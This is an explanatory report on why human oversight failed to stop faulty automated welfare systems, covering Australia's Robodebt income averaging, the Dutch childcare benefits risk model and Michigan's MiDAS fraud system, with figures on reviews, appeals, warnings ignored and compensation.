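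People who kept contesting a debt could take it to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, a body independent of the department, for merits review. In merits review, a tribunal reconsiders one administrative decision afresh on its facts and law. Some people had trouble getting that far. The tribunal could review only a final decision, and Carney describes a deliberate departmental practice of refusing to make one or delaying it.

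People who challenged their debts at the tribunal usually won. *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (Kyrou, 2024), a speech by the judge then heading the tribunal, gives the Royal Commission's count of the tribunal's first-tier decisions between 2016 and 2022. In 431 of them, the tribunal wasn't satisfied that a debt was accurate, because the department had used averaging. In about 114 others, it accepted averaging in the circumstances of the case.

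Other published counts are lower. In the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, the minister Bill Shorten attributes a figure of 424 to the same inquiry. The Royal Commission corrected its report four days after publishing it, which might explain the difference. Carney's figure of around 210 seems narrower, because he counts rulings that Robodebt was unlawful, whereas the 431 include decisions that found a particular debt unproven without rejecting the method. His 210 are most likely among the 431.

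By the larger count, the tribunal rejected averaging in about four out of five cases where it was at issue. It did much better than the reviewers in most of the experiments on risk scores, most likely because its members were independent of the department, could examine the law as well as the figures, and often had evidence that the software lacked. The people who appealed may also have had unusually strong cases, so the tribunal might not have overturned four-fifths of all the debts if it had reviewed them.

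Carney himself was one of the members. In March 2017 he held that averaged tax data couldn't prove a debt and that the method was unlawful. Before deciding, he ordered the department to answer specific legal questions and invited it to the hearing. The department didn't attend and left two of the questions unanswered.

Carney estimates that only about one in 2,000 debts reached this stage. He took the number of debts from the recipients' later class action and the number of reviews from a list compiled by the Royal Commission's staff. Because the department hadn't labelled the cases, someone had to search the files by hand for steady runs of fortnightly earnings, a sign that the figures were averages.

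The estimate is rough. One in 2,000 of 794,000 debts is about 400, close to the 431 adverse decisions. Adding the 114 decisions that accepted averaging gives 545, or about one for every 1,460 debts and one for every 965 of the 526,000 people. These ratios assume that each decision concerned one debt or one person. None of this changes the conclusion much, because at 20,000 notices a week, the department sent out 545 in less than five hours.

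The tribunal's rulings were effective overrides, since Human Services did what each one ordered for that person. It went on averaging everyone else's income.

### Warnings about the whole scheme

Senior officials received one error signal after another, beginning before the scheme existed.

| When | Error signal | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late 2014 | Government lawyers doubt that averaging fits the law | The Cabinet proposal doesn't mention averaging |
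| 2015 | Most people in the pilots don't make contact | The online system averages the income of people who don't reply |
| December 2016 to January 2017 | Widespread press reports of wrong debts | Human Services pauses the online system and later resumes it |
| From 2016 | Tribunal rulings against averaging | The department obeys each one in that case only |
| August 2018 | Outside solicitors advise that averaging isn't permissible | Their advice stays a draft |
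| March 2019 | Government lawyers advise that it can't prove a debt in the *Masterton* case | Human Services recalculates that debt and seeks more advice |

Social Services gave the 2014 advice after Human Services asked about the idea. Its lawyers pointed out that the law required the use of actual fortnightly income and were concerned that averaging might not comply. Separate policy advice said more bluntly that averaging didn't comply with the legislation and could produce incorrect debts.

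This warning initially reached the ministers. In February 2015 Human Services sent a briefing to its own minister, Marise Payne, and to the minister for Social Services, Scott Morrison. The briefing said Social Services had advised that the plan would need a change in the law. Morrison signed the briefing on 20 February, agreeing that the two departments should develop the proposal and consider the necessary changes.

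By 3 March, the draft proposal for Cabinet said no legislation was required. It left out averaging and falsely stated that the department would assess income the same way as before. The Royal Commission didn't find it credible that anyone closely involved thought the plan had really changed, because the proposal still involved 866,857 reviews and the expected savings had fallen only from A$1.2 billion to A$1.1 billion. Asking Parliament to change the law would have meant rewriting the rules for benefits people had received years earlier. Cabinet's expenditure committee approved the proposal on 25 March.

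Press reports in December 2016 and January 2017 gave those in charge a second clear opportunity to intervene. Newspapers and social media carried many accounts of people with demonstrably wrong debts, and one story described a young man's suicide. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community organisations, wrote to the minister for Human Services that averaging was producing inaccurate debts. The Royal Commission concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at this point.

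Human Services did pause the online system in January 2017 to fix problems with how recipients had experienced it, according to *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the National Anti-Corruption Commission's investigation of six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it. The account relies on an internal email and on testimony from Kathryn Campbell, then the head of the department, and doesn't show that every kind of recovery stopped. The system resumed after the Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent official who investigates complaints against the government, reported on it in April.

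The department had the power to halt the system and to modify it. It used both powers to work on other faults and make the process easier to deal with, but left the averaging in place. According to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, the Royal Commission found that the coded rules would stay in force until people changed them.

### The Ombudsman's investigation

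The Ombudsman opened his investigation in early 2017 and asked whether the scheme was legal. Social Services at first gave him only new in-house legal advice that Human Services could use averaged income "as a last resort" if a person hadn't supplied better information. The advice cited no statute or case.

When he pressed for any earlier advice, officials gave him the 2014 document. They explained the contradiction by claiming that the scheme had changed since then and that recipients could now correct the tax data. But that opportunity had been part of the plan from the start. It also didn't answer the legal objection, because failing to reply doesn't mean that someone earned the same amount every fortnight.

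The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a senior Social Services official, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. But the Ombudsman had reason to be suspicious, because he had seen two contradictory pieces of advice and a poor explanation for the difference. He still decided not to question the legal authority for averaging in his report, which concluded that the system's rules "accurately capture[d] the legislative and policy requirements". Human Services staff contributed a good deal to the report's text.

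The Ombudsman's report made the scheme harder to stop. Ministers and officials cited the report to journalists, opposition politicians, academics and a Senate committee as proof that the scheme was legal. The Ombudsman raised the legal question again in 2018, but Human Services persuaded him to leave it out of his next report, in 2019. Ben Green warned that having humans review single decisions can make a faulty system look safe. Here, an investigation of the whole system had the same effect.

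### Why the tribunal's rulings changed so little

The tribunal could set aside a debt but couldn't order the department to stop averaging. Its first tier heard social security cases in private and didn't publish the decisions. The second tier would usually have published its ruling on an appeal, but Human Services never appealed.

Human Services had ample grounds to refer the rulings to Social Services, which could consider an appeal. The two departments had agreed that Human Services would refer decisions involving a significant error of law, an important point of policy or likely press attention. If the departments accepted the rulings, they should have stopped using averages in this way. Instead, Human Services kept using the method and avoided an appeal that would have tested it.

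In May 2018, as Kyrou recounts, an official recommended in writing against challenging a ruling because an appeal would put averaging "squarely into the public arena" and might undermine the whole scheme. The department also failed to tell the tribunal about earlier adverse rulings when new cases came up, so applicants and members often had to work out the same objection for themselves.

The argument was public. AUSPUBLAW's *Robo-Debt Illegality*, an article by Carney on a public-law site, said in April 2018 that the government was "completely wrong in law" and had never appealed the rulings. A tribunal member then relied on Carney's criticisms in a decision against averaging. Human Services referred this decision to Social Services, which asked the law firm Clayton Utz for advice. In August 2018 the firm's draft said that the department couldn't determine a person's entitlement by averaging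 her employer-reported income. Nobody had the draft finalised, and the scheme continued for another 15 months.

Even officials who wanted to learn from the tribunal had few routine ways to do so. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) quotes the Royal Commission's finding that neither department had a system for reviewing the tribunal's decisions, identifying legal principles in them or bringing important cases to senior staff. The tribunal's replacement must now publish rulings that involve significant conclusions of law. Publishing the Robodebt rulings would have made them harder to ignore, though the departments already had copies of every decision against them.

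### How those involved defended themselves

Human Services justified its response to the tribunal by noting that some members accepted averaging. The 114 decisions confirm this. But an appeal is the normal way to settle a disagreement between tribunal members, and the department's lawyers had found no legal error in the adverse rulings.

Bundy told the Royal Commission that her branch of 400 people couldn't read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. She also said that she hadn't read the 2014 advice, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). It is reasonable that she didn't read everything herself, but the total works out at about 33 decisions a year for each member of staff. Staff had other work, but they didn't need to study every case closely to notice hundreds with the same objection. Her evidence supports the criticism that the department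 had no proper system for finding such cases.

The ministers responsible for the two departments maintained that they were recovering taxpayers' money from people who weren't entitled to it. After April 2017 they could also cite the Ombudsman in their defence. The Royal Commission accused Alan Tudge, then the minister for Human Services, of using the media to discourage criticism. According to the Goulburn Post, the Commission also said that Christian Porter, then the minister for Social Services, should at least have told his department to show him any legal advice it held on the basis for the scheme. Although a minister can't be expected to find a hidden document, he can ask whether one exists, especially when people are publicly questioning the debts.

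In Morrison's favour, the briefing he signed expected the departments to consider changing the law, and officials drafted the later proposal that said this was unnecessary. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that he had not engaged in corrupt conduct, and neither had Campbell, Catherine Halbert (a Social Services official) or Annette Musolino (formerly Human Services' chief lawyer). It did find corrupt conduct by Wilson and by Mark Withnell, a senior manager at Human Services. Withnell had intentionally misled Social Services officers while they prepared the Cabinet proposal.

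Neither faces prosecution based on that investigation. The anti-corruption body decided on the balance of probabilities, and important admissions from its hearings were inadmissible in a criminal trial. Clearing the other four of corruption doesn't mean they managed the scheme well, which the body didn't have to decide.

The Royal Commission attributed the failure to more than individual misconduct. It described a rushed scheme, little interest in whether it was legal, little thought for people on benefits, and officials who went to great lengths to help ministers find savings. It also blamed a political culture that treated people on welfare as a burden or as likely cheats. In its 2023 response, the Australian Government said that ministers of the former government bore "ultimate responsibility". The former government's political opponents wrote that response, but the conclusion is hard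 to dispute because ministers had the authority to end the scheme at any time.

### Why it ended in November 2019

Two people took the government to the Federal Court in 2019, in *Masterton* and *Amato*. A ruling there would be public and would settle a legal question that the department had kept from reaching the tribunal's second tier.

In March 2019 the Australian Government Solicitor's office told Human Services that income averaging couldn't establish a debt in *Masterton*, because the applicant's income had varied. The department could defend averaging and get a ruling, or recalculate the debt from other evidence, arrive at zero and hope the case would end. It chose to recalculate, correcting one person's debt to avoid a decision about everybody else's.

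It also agreed to ask the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, for advice. In September, the Solicitor-General advised that averaged tax data couldn't support a debt without further evidence that the person had earned a steady fortnightly income over exactly the period the employer had reported. The government then agreed to settle *Amato* and accepted a court declaration that averaged income information couldn't satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed.

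On 19 November 2019, shortly before the settlement became formal, the minister for Government Services announced that the department would no longer raise debts solely on the basis of averaging. (Kyrou dates the final end of the scheme to June 2020.) The government had received essentially the same legal objection five years earlier, but now it faced an opponent in a court whose judgment it couldn't keep private, and it had advice from a lawyer it could hardly overrule.

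Even this depended on averaging being against the law. Carney doubts that, without a change of government, the institutions of the time would have stopped a scheme that had the same mathematical fault but was lawful. That is speculative, but the record before 2019 supports him. The press, welfare groups and tribunals, in hundreds of decisions, had all pointed to the errors, and the department kept averaging. More recently, a department paused automated cancellations of benefits once it realised that they didn't match the legislation, though Carney says it acted very late.

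Recipients began a class action on the day of the November announcement. In May 2020 the Solicitor-General advised that the government would lose if it fought their claim for repayment, and the government said it would refund or cancel debts based wholly or partly on averaging. It refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people. Carney puts the total refunded or written off at A$1.751 billion.

The government settled the class action in November 2020, on the day the trial was due to start. An appeal then challenged the compensation as inadequate. The Federal Court approved a settlement of that appeal on 23 June 2026, adding A$475 million. Carney puts the full cost of this second settlement at A$548.5 million and the overall total at A$2.4 billion, which is slightly more than the sum of the amounts he lists. No payment could undo all the harm, as The New Daily reported that several people had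 taken their own lives while the government pursued them for false debts.

### Which conditions for oversight were missing

In the online stage, nobody in the department had the power to act on most individual debts, because no official checked the calculation before the letter went out. The department therefore didn't meet even the first of Sterz and colleagues' four conditions for those debts. Recipients had some power to correct the figures, but many lacked the necessary records and didn't know how the software would use their answers.

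The staff who later handled cases could have changed individual debts, but they often lacked the information that compliance officers used to get from employers. Their intentions are harder to judge. Some may have wanted to get each debt right but believed, as Bundy said people in the department did, that tax data was good enough. Tribunal members seem to have met all four conditions in most of the cases that reached them, but those cases covered only a tiny share of the debts.

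The government had the power to halt or change the scheme as a whole. Human Services had paused the online system in 2017, and in 2019 the minister ended sole reliance on averaging with an announcement. But decision-makers lacked some of the information they needed. Cabinet didn't know that the plan involved averaging, and the Royal Commission found that nobody had told the secretary of Social Services about the adverse tribunal rulings, even though the law required the secretary to take account of them. Together, the departments had all the information they needed to stop the scheme, but it was spread among people with different amounts of authority.

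But much of this ignorance was deliberate. Officials left averaging out of the Cabinet proposal, misled the Ombudsman and advised against an appeal because it would attract attention. That makes intentions the most serious failure at this level. There is much less evidence about self-control. Someone might have resolved to stop the scheme and then given in to pressure, but the known decisions look more like efforts to keep it going.

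The Ombudsman could demand documents and publish his findings but couldn't order a halt, so his influence depended on what he was willing to say in public. According to Carney, the Royal Commission found a culture of "keeping in with government" that led his office to leave strong investigative powers unused and keep its doubts about legality out of its reports.

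## How did the Dutch childcare benefits scandal fail at both levels?

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority demanded large repayments from tens of thousands of parents, often over minor mistakes, and treated many of them as fraudsters. It had used a self-learning risk model since 2013, but an official decided every case the model selected, unlike in the online stage of Robodebt. Many of the families got into trouble without the model selecting them, although people often cite the scandal as an example of algorithmic harm.

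### The all-or-nothing rule

Dutch parents who work or study can claim a benefit that covers part of the cost of registered childcare. The state pays up to 96% of the cost for low-income families and 33.3% for high-income families, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), a report on the risk model. Parents pay the rest, known as their own contribution. The tax authority paid the benefit in advance and calculated the final amount later, so there were always some parents who had to pay something back.

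Until October 2019, officials applied the law so strictly that they could treat a parent's whole claim as unjustified if some information was missing or she had not paid a small part of her contribution. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a letter to parliament from the junior finance minister dated 8 December, confirms that officials then stopped the benefit, reclaimed it, or both.

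Suppose a year of childcare costs €12,000 and a mother on a low income receives 96% of it, or €11,520. She should pay the remaining €480 but pays only €430. A proportional rule would count the €11,950 that the childcare centre received:

correct benefit = 0.96 × €11,950 = €11,472

overpayment = €11,520 − €11,472 = €48

Under the strict rule, she could owe the full €11,520. The rule was harshest on the families with the least money, since a high-income family that left the same €50 unpaid had received only 33.3% of the cost and could owe €3,996.

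A parent who couldn't repay at once could ask for a personal payment plan, unless officials had labelled her as having acted with "intent or gross negligence". They sometimes applied this label automatically to debts above a threshold, which Amnesty International gives as €3,000. The mother in the example would have been well over it. The label also kept parents out of debt counselling, and NL Times reported that the government deliberately didn't tell victims they had it. Some debts reached six figures, according to OpenGlobalRights' *Hollow rights victories?*, and families lost their homes or broke up.

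Failures like these can happen without an algorithm. Politico's *Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe* (2022) opens with Chermaine Leysner, who received a demand in 2012 to repay childcare benefits going back to 2008. The tax authority didn't have the risk model until 2013.

### How the risk classification model worked

Staff at the tax authority's benefits office built the model in 2013 for rent and childcare benefits. It estimated how likely an application was to contain errors, and officials checked the riskiest applications by hand. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), an earlier letter from the same minister dated 26 November, describes the process.

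The staff first trained the model on thousands of applications that officials had already judged correct or incorrect. The training measured how strongly each of a few dozen indicators was associated with errors, and produced a scorecard that assigned points for each indicator. Once a month, before the office paid out benefits, the model used the scorecard to give each new application, and each change to an existing one, a risk score between 0 and 1. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90% of applications scored below 0.2.

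Officials received as many of the highest-scoring applications as they had time to check. An employee told investigators that the number was 100 a month. But the model selected about 26,000 childcare applications over 80 months, or around 325 a month, so the number must often have been higher.

The childcare indicators included income, existing benefit debts, the number of children, the distance between home and childcare, whether the applicant had a partner, and whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The office included nationality partly because of the "Bulgarian fraud", in which criminals brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names. Staff also believed that applicants without Dutch nationality made more mistakes.

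The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) examined this indicator in its 2020 report *Belastingdienst/Toeslagen De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, which reproduces part of the May 2018 scorecard. One value of the nationality field, grouped with missing and unknown entries, scored 8 points, and the other scored −1. The scorecard doesn't show which value meant what, but the head of the benefits office testified that lacking Dutch nationality raised the risk, so applicants without it presumably got the 8 points. She added that nationality alone couldn't produce a high score.

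The office removed nationality from the childcare model in October 2018 because it no longer helped to predict errors. But in one month of 2019, people without Dutch nationality were still overrepresented among the 1,000 highest childcare scores, as were city dwellers, people without a partner and families with several children in childcare. DutchReview's *Dutch tax authorities specifically targeted low-income individuals for fraud* reports that 82.3% of the thousand had household incomes below €20,000. The Ministerie van Financiën pointed out that some of this reflects who receives the largest benefits, but conceded that it couldn't rule out bias. A 2022 analysis found that a second indicator, based on the age of an applicant's citizen service number, had a discriminatory effect too.

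### What the officials saw

The officials who checked the selected applications knew neither the risk scores nor why they had been selected. They compared each application with the legal requirements and asked the parent for documents if something seemed wrong.

This differs from most experiments on risk scores, in which people saw the machine's prediction and gave it too much or too little weight. The officials here didn't see the score, so they couldn't defer to it, and automation bias probably explains little of what went wrong. An official who guessed why a file was on her desk may have read it more suspiciously, but nobody has measured this.

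Hiding the score had some merit, since reviewers tend to do better when they form their own judgement first. But the office also hid the reasons for the score, so officials couldn't notice that nationality had helped to put a family under scrutiny, or tell the data specialists that an indicator was misleading. The minister later wrote that the two groups needed a proper way to exchange such feedback.

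However, the staff used the officials' decisions as new training examples for the model, which probably made things worse. When an official rejected a claim because the mother was €50 short, the model could learn that applications like hers were incorrect and give similar families higher scores. The first letter contains some evidence of this. A small own contribution often added a lot to the score because officials had found more errors among parents who paid little, who mostly have low incomes.

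The staff also trained the model on some randomly chosen applications. That would reduce the distortion from learning only about families already under suspicion, but it wouldn't help if the officials judged the random cases by the same strict rule. Unlike the tutors' feedback on the statistics course, the officials' decisions regularly changed the system, so their mistakes could spread to later cases.

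### Fraud teams, blacklist and watch list

The model was one of several ways in which a family could come under scrutiny.

| Route | How the office chose families | What happened to them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk classification model | The highest risk scores each month | Officials checked the application |
| "High benefit, high risk" | A yearly benefit above a fixed amount | Officials checked the application |
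| CAF fraud team | Tips about organisers of fraud, often childcare providers | Officials could check every parent who used the provider |
| FSV blacklist | Staff picked from incoming fraud tips | Staff recorded them as a possible fraud risk |
| Watch list | Fraud staff added people by hand | Officials checked every later application or change, often for years |

CAF (the Combiteam Aanpak Facilitators) ran from 2013 to 2019 and looked for people who organised benefit fraud. In one case, a tip about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality led staff to retrieve data on all 6,047 applicants with that nationality, which took only a database query. The data protection authority found this kind of search discriminatory, as it did the nationality indicator in the model.

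About half of the people on the FSV blacklist were also on the watch list. The Dutch Ministry of Finance couldn't explain why staff had added one person and not another.

These routes had some links to the model. Staff used some cases from the blacklist's predecessor to train it, and later added the results of checks on people from the watch list. In December 2021, the minister told parliament that the CAF investigations hadn't used the model, but the following April parliament learned that staff had added its risk scores to some of them. In 2023, the consultancy PwC found that using the scores in joint investigations with other bodies hadn't directly led officials to cut or stop benefits.

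### How much of the harm came from the model

Dienst Toeslagen, the benefits office and now a separate agency, published the best figures in *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024). The model selected nearly 93,000 applications, including those for rent benefit, and officials reduced or stopped the benefit in 60% to 70% of them. The applications came from just over 80,000 people, of whom about 5,500 are recognised victims of the scandal.

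By mid-2021 the government had compensated 19,000 parents, and it has compensated more since. So the model selected fewer than three in ten of the recognised victims. Even for those victims, the overlap doesn't show that selection caused the harm, because officials might have checked the same family for another reason.

The agency then compared 600 childcare files that the model had selected with 600 that officials had checked under the "high benefit, high risk" rule. It sampled equal numbers of files for each outcome, such as a stopped or an increased benefit, so the sample can't show how often each outcome occurred, but it can show whether officials treated the two groups differently during the checks. When files chosen because the parent was a known victim are excluded, 146 of 500 parents in the model's group were recognised victims, against 145 of 500 in the other. Officials telephoned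 96 people in the model's group and 77 in the other.

After checking an application, officials could flag the parent so that a person would also review every later change. They did this, however, in more of the model's 600 files (233) than of the others (186). Officials also gave the "intent or gross negligence" label to nearly 12% of the childcare applicants the model selected, but the agency had no comparable figure for applicants selected in other ways.

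Dienst Toeslagen concluded that there was no sign of harsher treatment after the model selected a family. It was investigating itself, although two outside professors validated the design and results. Its staff recorded only which steps officials had taken, not whether any decision was right. Still, the nearly identical numbers of victims fit the rest of the evidence. Officials did much the same harm to families selected by a simple threshold.

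The model still did harm, because it helped decide who had to go through these checks. A random selection of the same size would also have exposed families to the strict rule, but it would have spread the risk more evenly across incomes and nationalities. The 2024 parliamentary inquiry found that the model led to unequal treatment and stigmatised people. OpenGlobalRights writes that the overwhelming majority of the scandal's victims had immigrant backgrounds, which fits both the model's selections and the fraud staff's own searches.

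Being selected for a check could also hurt people in itself. Amnesty International writes that selection suspended people's benefits, but Dienst Toeslagen says that existing benefits continued at the old rate during a check. New applicants did have to wait, sometimes for several months, and the Ministerie van Financiën accepted that this could cause them financial difficulty.

The scandal is strong evidence that a risk model can direct a harsh process at people who are already vulnerable, but only weak evidence about what happens when an algorithm makes the decisions, because this model didn't make them. Amnesty International, one of the model's strongest critics, calls the model "a small but important" part of the scandal.

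### Why officials and courts didn't correct the errors

Officials often decided without the evidence they needed. If a parent didn't send the requested documents, or the office lost them, officials could wrongly cut the benefit. The law required them to send a reminder and wait for a reply before stopping a benefit, but in some work processes the office sent the reminder and stopped the benefit at the same time.

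The agency's sample included 100 cases in which officials had stopped a parent's childcare benefit after the model selected it. The officials had written to 92 of these parents. Of those, 88 did not answer in full, and officials sent reminders to six. Parents who asked what was wrong with their application often got no explanation, so even those who replied might not have known which document would help.

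Parents could object to a decision and then appeal to a court, but few did. The nearly 93,000 selected applications led to 3,700 objections, about one for every 25 applications, and 334 appeals, about one for every 280. In the agency's sample of 600 childcare files from the model, 67 parents had objected or asked for a revision, and 46 of them succeeded. Parents who objected may have had stronger cases than those who didn't, but the success rate suggests that many wrong decisions stood because nobody challenged them.

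An appeal didn't help if the official had followed the strict rule correctly. The Council of State, the highest court for these cases, accepted for years that a parent who couldn't show she had paid her full contribution had no right to any of the benefit. A judge could read the mother's file carefully, confirm that €50 was missing, and uphold the whole debt.

On 23 October 2019, the Council of State changed its position and ruled that the office could take proportionality into account and reclaim only part of the money. The statute hadn't changed, which suggests the court could have interpreted it this way earlier. In 2021 the court acknowledged that it had kept to its strict interpretation for too long. According to BTW Media, the 2024 inquiry blamed the judiciary as well as the government and parliament.

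Until that ruling, the officials could fairly say they were applying the law as the country's highest administrative court understood it. That was a better defence than anyone had in Robodebt, where the department avoided getting a ruling. But no court had told the Dutch officials to skip reminders, or to label parents as grossly negligent because of the size of a debt.

### Warnings to the people in charge

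The first doubts about the model came in 2013, the year the office introduced it, when the deputy National Ombudsman questioned the nationality indicator. After the office explained it, he replied that the rules weren't discriminatory in design but could be in practice. The office had enough data to find out whether they were, but didn't properly examine whom the model was selecting until late 2019, when an outside advisory committee asked.

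In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a senior legal adviser at the benefits office, wrote a memo about a CAF investigation into a childminding agency. She concluded that the office had treated the parents wrongly and should compensate them. Her managers didn't follow the advice, and the public learned of the memo only in 2020. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman published *No Power Play but Fair Play* (title translated from Dutch), a report on 232 families from the same investigation. He found the office's approach disproportionately harsh, but he could only recommend remedies.

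Within five months, the office's own lawyer and an independent investigator had both told it that it had mistreated the same group of parents. Four public advisory bodies had also warned in 2016 and 2017 that the benefits system could quickly push people into serious debt. The strict rule stayed in force for another two years.

The data protection authority had more power, but it depended on the tax authority for information. In April 2017 the regulator received a tip that the benefits office was recording parents' dual nationalities. That July the tax authority replied that it had no such data and didn't use nationality to choose whom to check. Both statements were wrong, and the head of the benefits office corrected them only in April 2019. According to Nextens' *Fiscus werkte tegen in het onderzoek van de Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens*, the regulator's chair, Aleid Wolfsen, said the tax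 authority had misled his investigators several times.

In July 2020, the regulator found three violations: keeping Dutch applicants' dual nationalities on file, using nationality in the risk model, and using it to search for organised fraud. According to Computable, the tax authority should have erased the dual nationalities in January 2014. The regulator fined the finance minister €2.75 million in December 2021. A separate €3.7 million fine for the FSV blacklist followed in April 2022. By then, the tax authority had stopped using both the model and the blacklist.

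Parliament was also slow to get information. In October 2021, after Amnesty International published its report, MP Renske Leijten asked the government to disclose how the model worked. A month later, two years after the office had last used the model, the Ministry of Finance sent more than 70 documents. It couldn't promise that the set was complete, because staff hadn't filed most of the documents centrally.

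### How the model ended

The office stopped using the model in November 2019 because objections and complaints were piling up and managers needed the reviewers to deal with them. The decision had little to do with the model's faults. In July 2020, five months after a Dutch court ended SyRI, another government system for profiling possible fraud, the management team formally halted the model because it didn't comply with the GDPR. The office hadn't adequately described the privacy risks or what it would do about them. It adopted the required assessment only in March 2021, when the model was no longer in use.

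Halting the model was technically and legally easy, since the office only had to choose applications in some other way. But if managers had switched it off in 2017 and changed nothing else, the strict rule, the fraud teams, the blacklist and the "high benefit, high risk" checks would have remained. Officials would have gone on reclaiming whole benefits, though perhaps from a somewhat different group of parents.

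The main parts of the process ended within a few months of one another. The court ruled against the strict rule in October 2019, the office stopped using the model in November, and the tax authority switched off the blacklist in February 2020. The people with authority over the system had to change both the software and the rules and working habits around it.

### Resignation and compensation

A parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020 that the government had done parents an unprecedented injustice and violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. The cabinet resigned in January 2021. The second inquiry, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law"), reported in February 2024 and criticised the model in more detail. It found that the model's designers hadn't corrected for bias, that the office had passed on unlawfully processed data and risk scores, and that the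 indicators weren't statistically relevant. The last finding conflicts with the minister's account that the office tested every indicator for predictive value before using it.

The number of families affected is still uncertain. An early estimate was that 26,000 parents had been wrongly treated as fraudsters, but by mid-2021 about 42,000 had come forward. The government had promised each wrongly accused parent at least €30,000. A flat sum let it pay people before calculating their losses, though it still had to decide who was a victim.

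The finance ministry may have misjudged who was a victim. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that the ministry had paid €30,000 or more each to at least 20,000 parents who weren't victims, despite warnings from officials. NRC relied on seven closely involved people and on internal emails and memos, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). If the figure is right, these payments came to at least €600 million, and the official count of victims is too high, including the count of 5,500 among the people the model selected.

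### Which conditions for oversight failed

The officials who reviewed applications could approve or cut a benefit, but the strict rule didn't let them reclaim just the €48 in the example. They therefore lacked causal power over the part of the decision that did the most damage. They also lacked epistemic access whenever they decided without a parent's documents. Their intentions are less clear. Amnesty International writes that the tax authority had to recover enough money to pay for its fraud work, which gave it a reason to reclaim as much as possible, but individual officials may not have shared that aim. There is little evidence either way about their self-control.

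The judges had the file, and the 2019 ruling showed that they also had the power to soften the rule. Their failure fits Sterz and colleagues' conditions less neatly, because they may have intended to do what they thought their role required but been wrong about what the law allowed.

At system level, the office's managers had the power to halt the model, since they did so. But they didn't know whom it selected, and this was largely their own fault because they hadn't looked. The strict rule was harder for them to change while the Council of State upheld it, but ministers could have proposed a new law. Ignorance is a poor explanation for how the office treated the parents in the CAF case from 2017 on, because its own lawyer and the Ombudsman had both described the problem. The office's intentions were the more serious failure in that case. The regulator had suitable intentions and real powers,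 but it lacked the information it needed because the tax authority gave it false answers for two years.

### Comparison with Robodebt

Dutch officials checked every application the model selected and still reclaimed far too much, whereas no official checked the debts in Robodebt's online stage. Australians who reached the tribunal usually won, but the Dutch Council of State accepted the strict rule, so parents could lose even after a careful, independent review. In both countries, government lawyers had identified the problem years before it ended. The Dutch Ombudsman openly criticised the benefits office in 2017, while the Australian Ombudsman left his legal doubts out of his report, yet both practices continued until the autumn of 2019, when the governments could no longer ignore the courts. Robodebt is more useful for understanding automation, because its calculation was wrong for almost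 anyone with an irregular income, but the Dutch case is better evidence that human reviewers offer little protection when the rule they have to apply is at fault.

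## What happened when a government system was stopped?

Officials and judges have stopped other faulty systems besides Robodebt and the one at the Dutch benefits office. A state agency in Michigan ended automatic fraud findings after 22 months. A Dutch court ruled against the law behind a profiling system called SyRI, and the city of Amsterdam dropped a fraud model after a trial. An Australian department paused benefit cancellations that didn't comply with the law. In Michigan and Australia, stopping took one decision, but repairing the system and repaying people took years.

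### Michigan's unemployment fraud system

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. The software cost $47 million, according to FOX 17 (2016). It processed unemployment claims, looked for fraud, and in many cases issued the fraud finding and penalty itself. Government Technology reported that it did this without human backup until 7 August 2015, on cases dating back as far as 2007. According to WDET's *Feds say Michigan Must Reopen Unemployment Fraud Cases* (2016), MiDAS penalised about 30,000 people a total of roughly $60 million, or around $2,000 each.

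The agency had the power to end the automatic findings itself, and did so in August 2015. From then on, trained staff had to investigate and decide every fraud case. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's final statement on the affair, *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), gives no reason for the timing. Public criticism is a likely reason, but the agency had conceded little. Three days after the automatic findings ended, Michigan Public's *Michigan's unemployment system is an automated mess* (2015) reported that state officials still credited MiDAS with saving money and rooting out fraud. The following spring, a spokesman told WDET that "there's nothing wrong with the system" and blamed employers for supplying inaccurate information.

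The halt protected future claimants but left the earlier accusations in force. Much of the pressure on the agency in 2016 concerned these old cases. WDET reported that the state's Auditor General had found almost all of the penalised people innocent, and Sander Levin, a member of Congress from the Detroit area, demanded a review. A state law prohibited the agency from re-examining old fraud cases, but federal labour officials said the ban didn't apply because Michigan had been out of compliance with federal law when it made the accusations. The federal government could also withhold $100 million if the state refused to review the cases.

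The agency reviewed 22,427 cases in 2016 and overturned 93% of them. In January 2017 it agreed to review the rest, and the next month it settled a federal lawsuit by formally committing to the changes it had made in August 2015. By August 2017 it was refunding more than $20.8 million. The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) puts the number of people wrongly accused at about 40,000. It reports that they waited nearly nine years for a further $20 million settlement.

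The agency kept using MiDAS for other work. In 2021 a lawyer told Bridge Michigan that people called him every day with problems similar to the old ones, although staff now had to review all accusations of fraud. Dale (2023), the agency's director, called the system antiquated and said work on a $78 million replacement had begun the year before. According to Axios' *Michigan cracks down on unemployment fraud* (2023), the state expected the new system to be fully in place by 2025, ten years after it stopped the automatic findings.

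### Did adding staff reduce the errors?

Michigan offers a rare comparison because the agency reviewed both the fraud findings that MiDAS made alone and those where it referred the case to an investigator.

| | MiDAS alone | MiDAS, then an investigator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fraud findings reviewed | 40,195 | 22,589 |
| Share reversed | 85% | 44% |
| Approximate number reversed | 34,200 | 9,900 |

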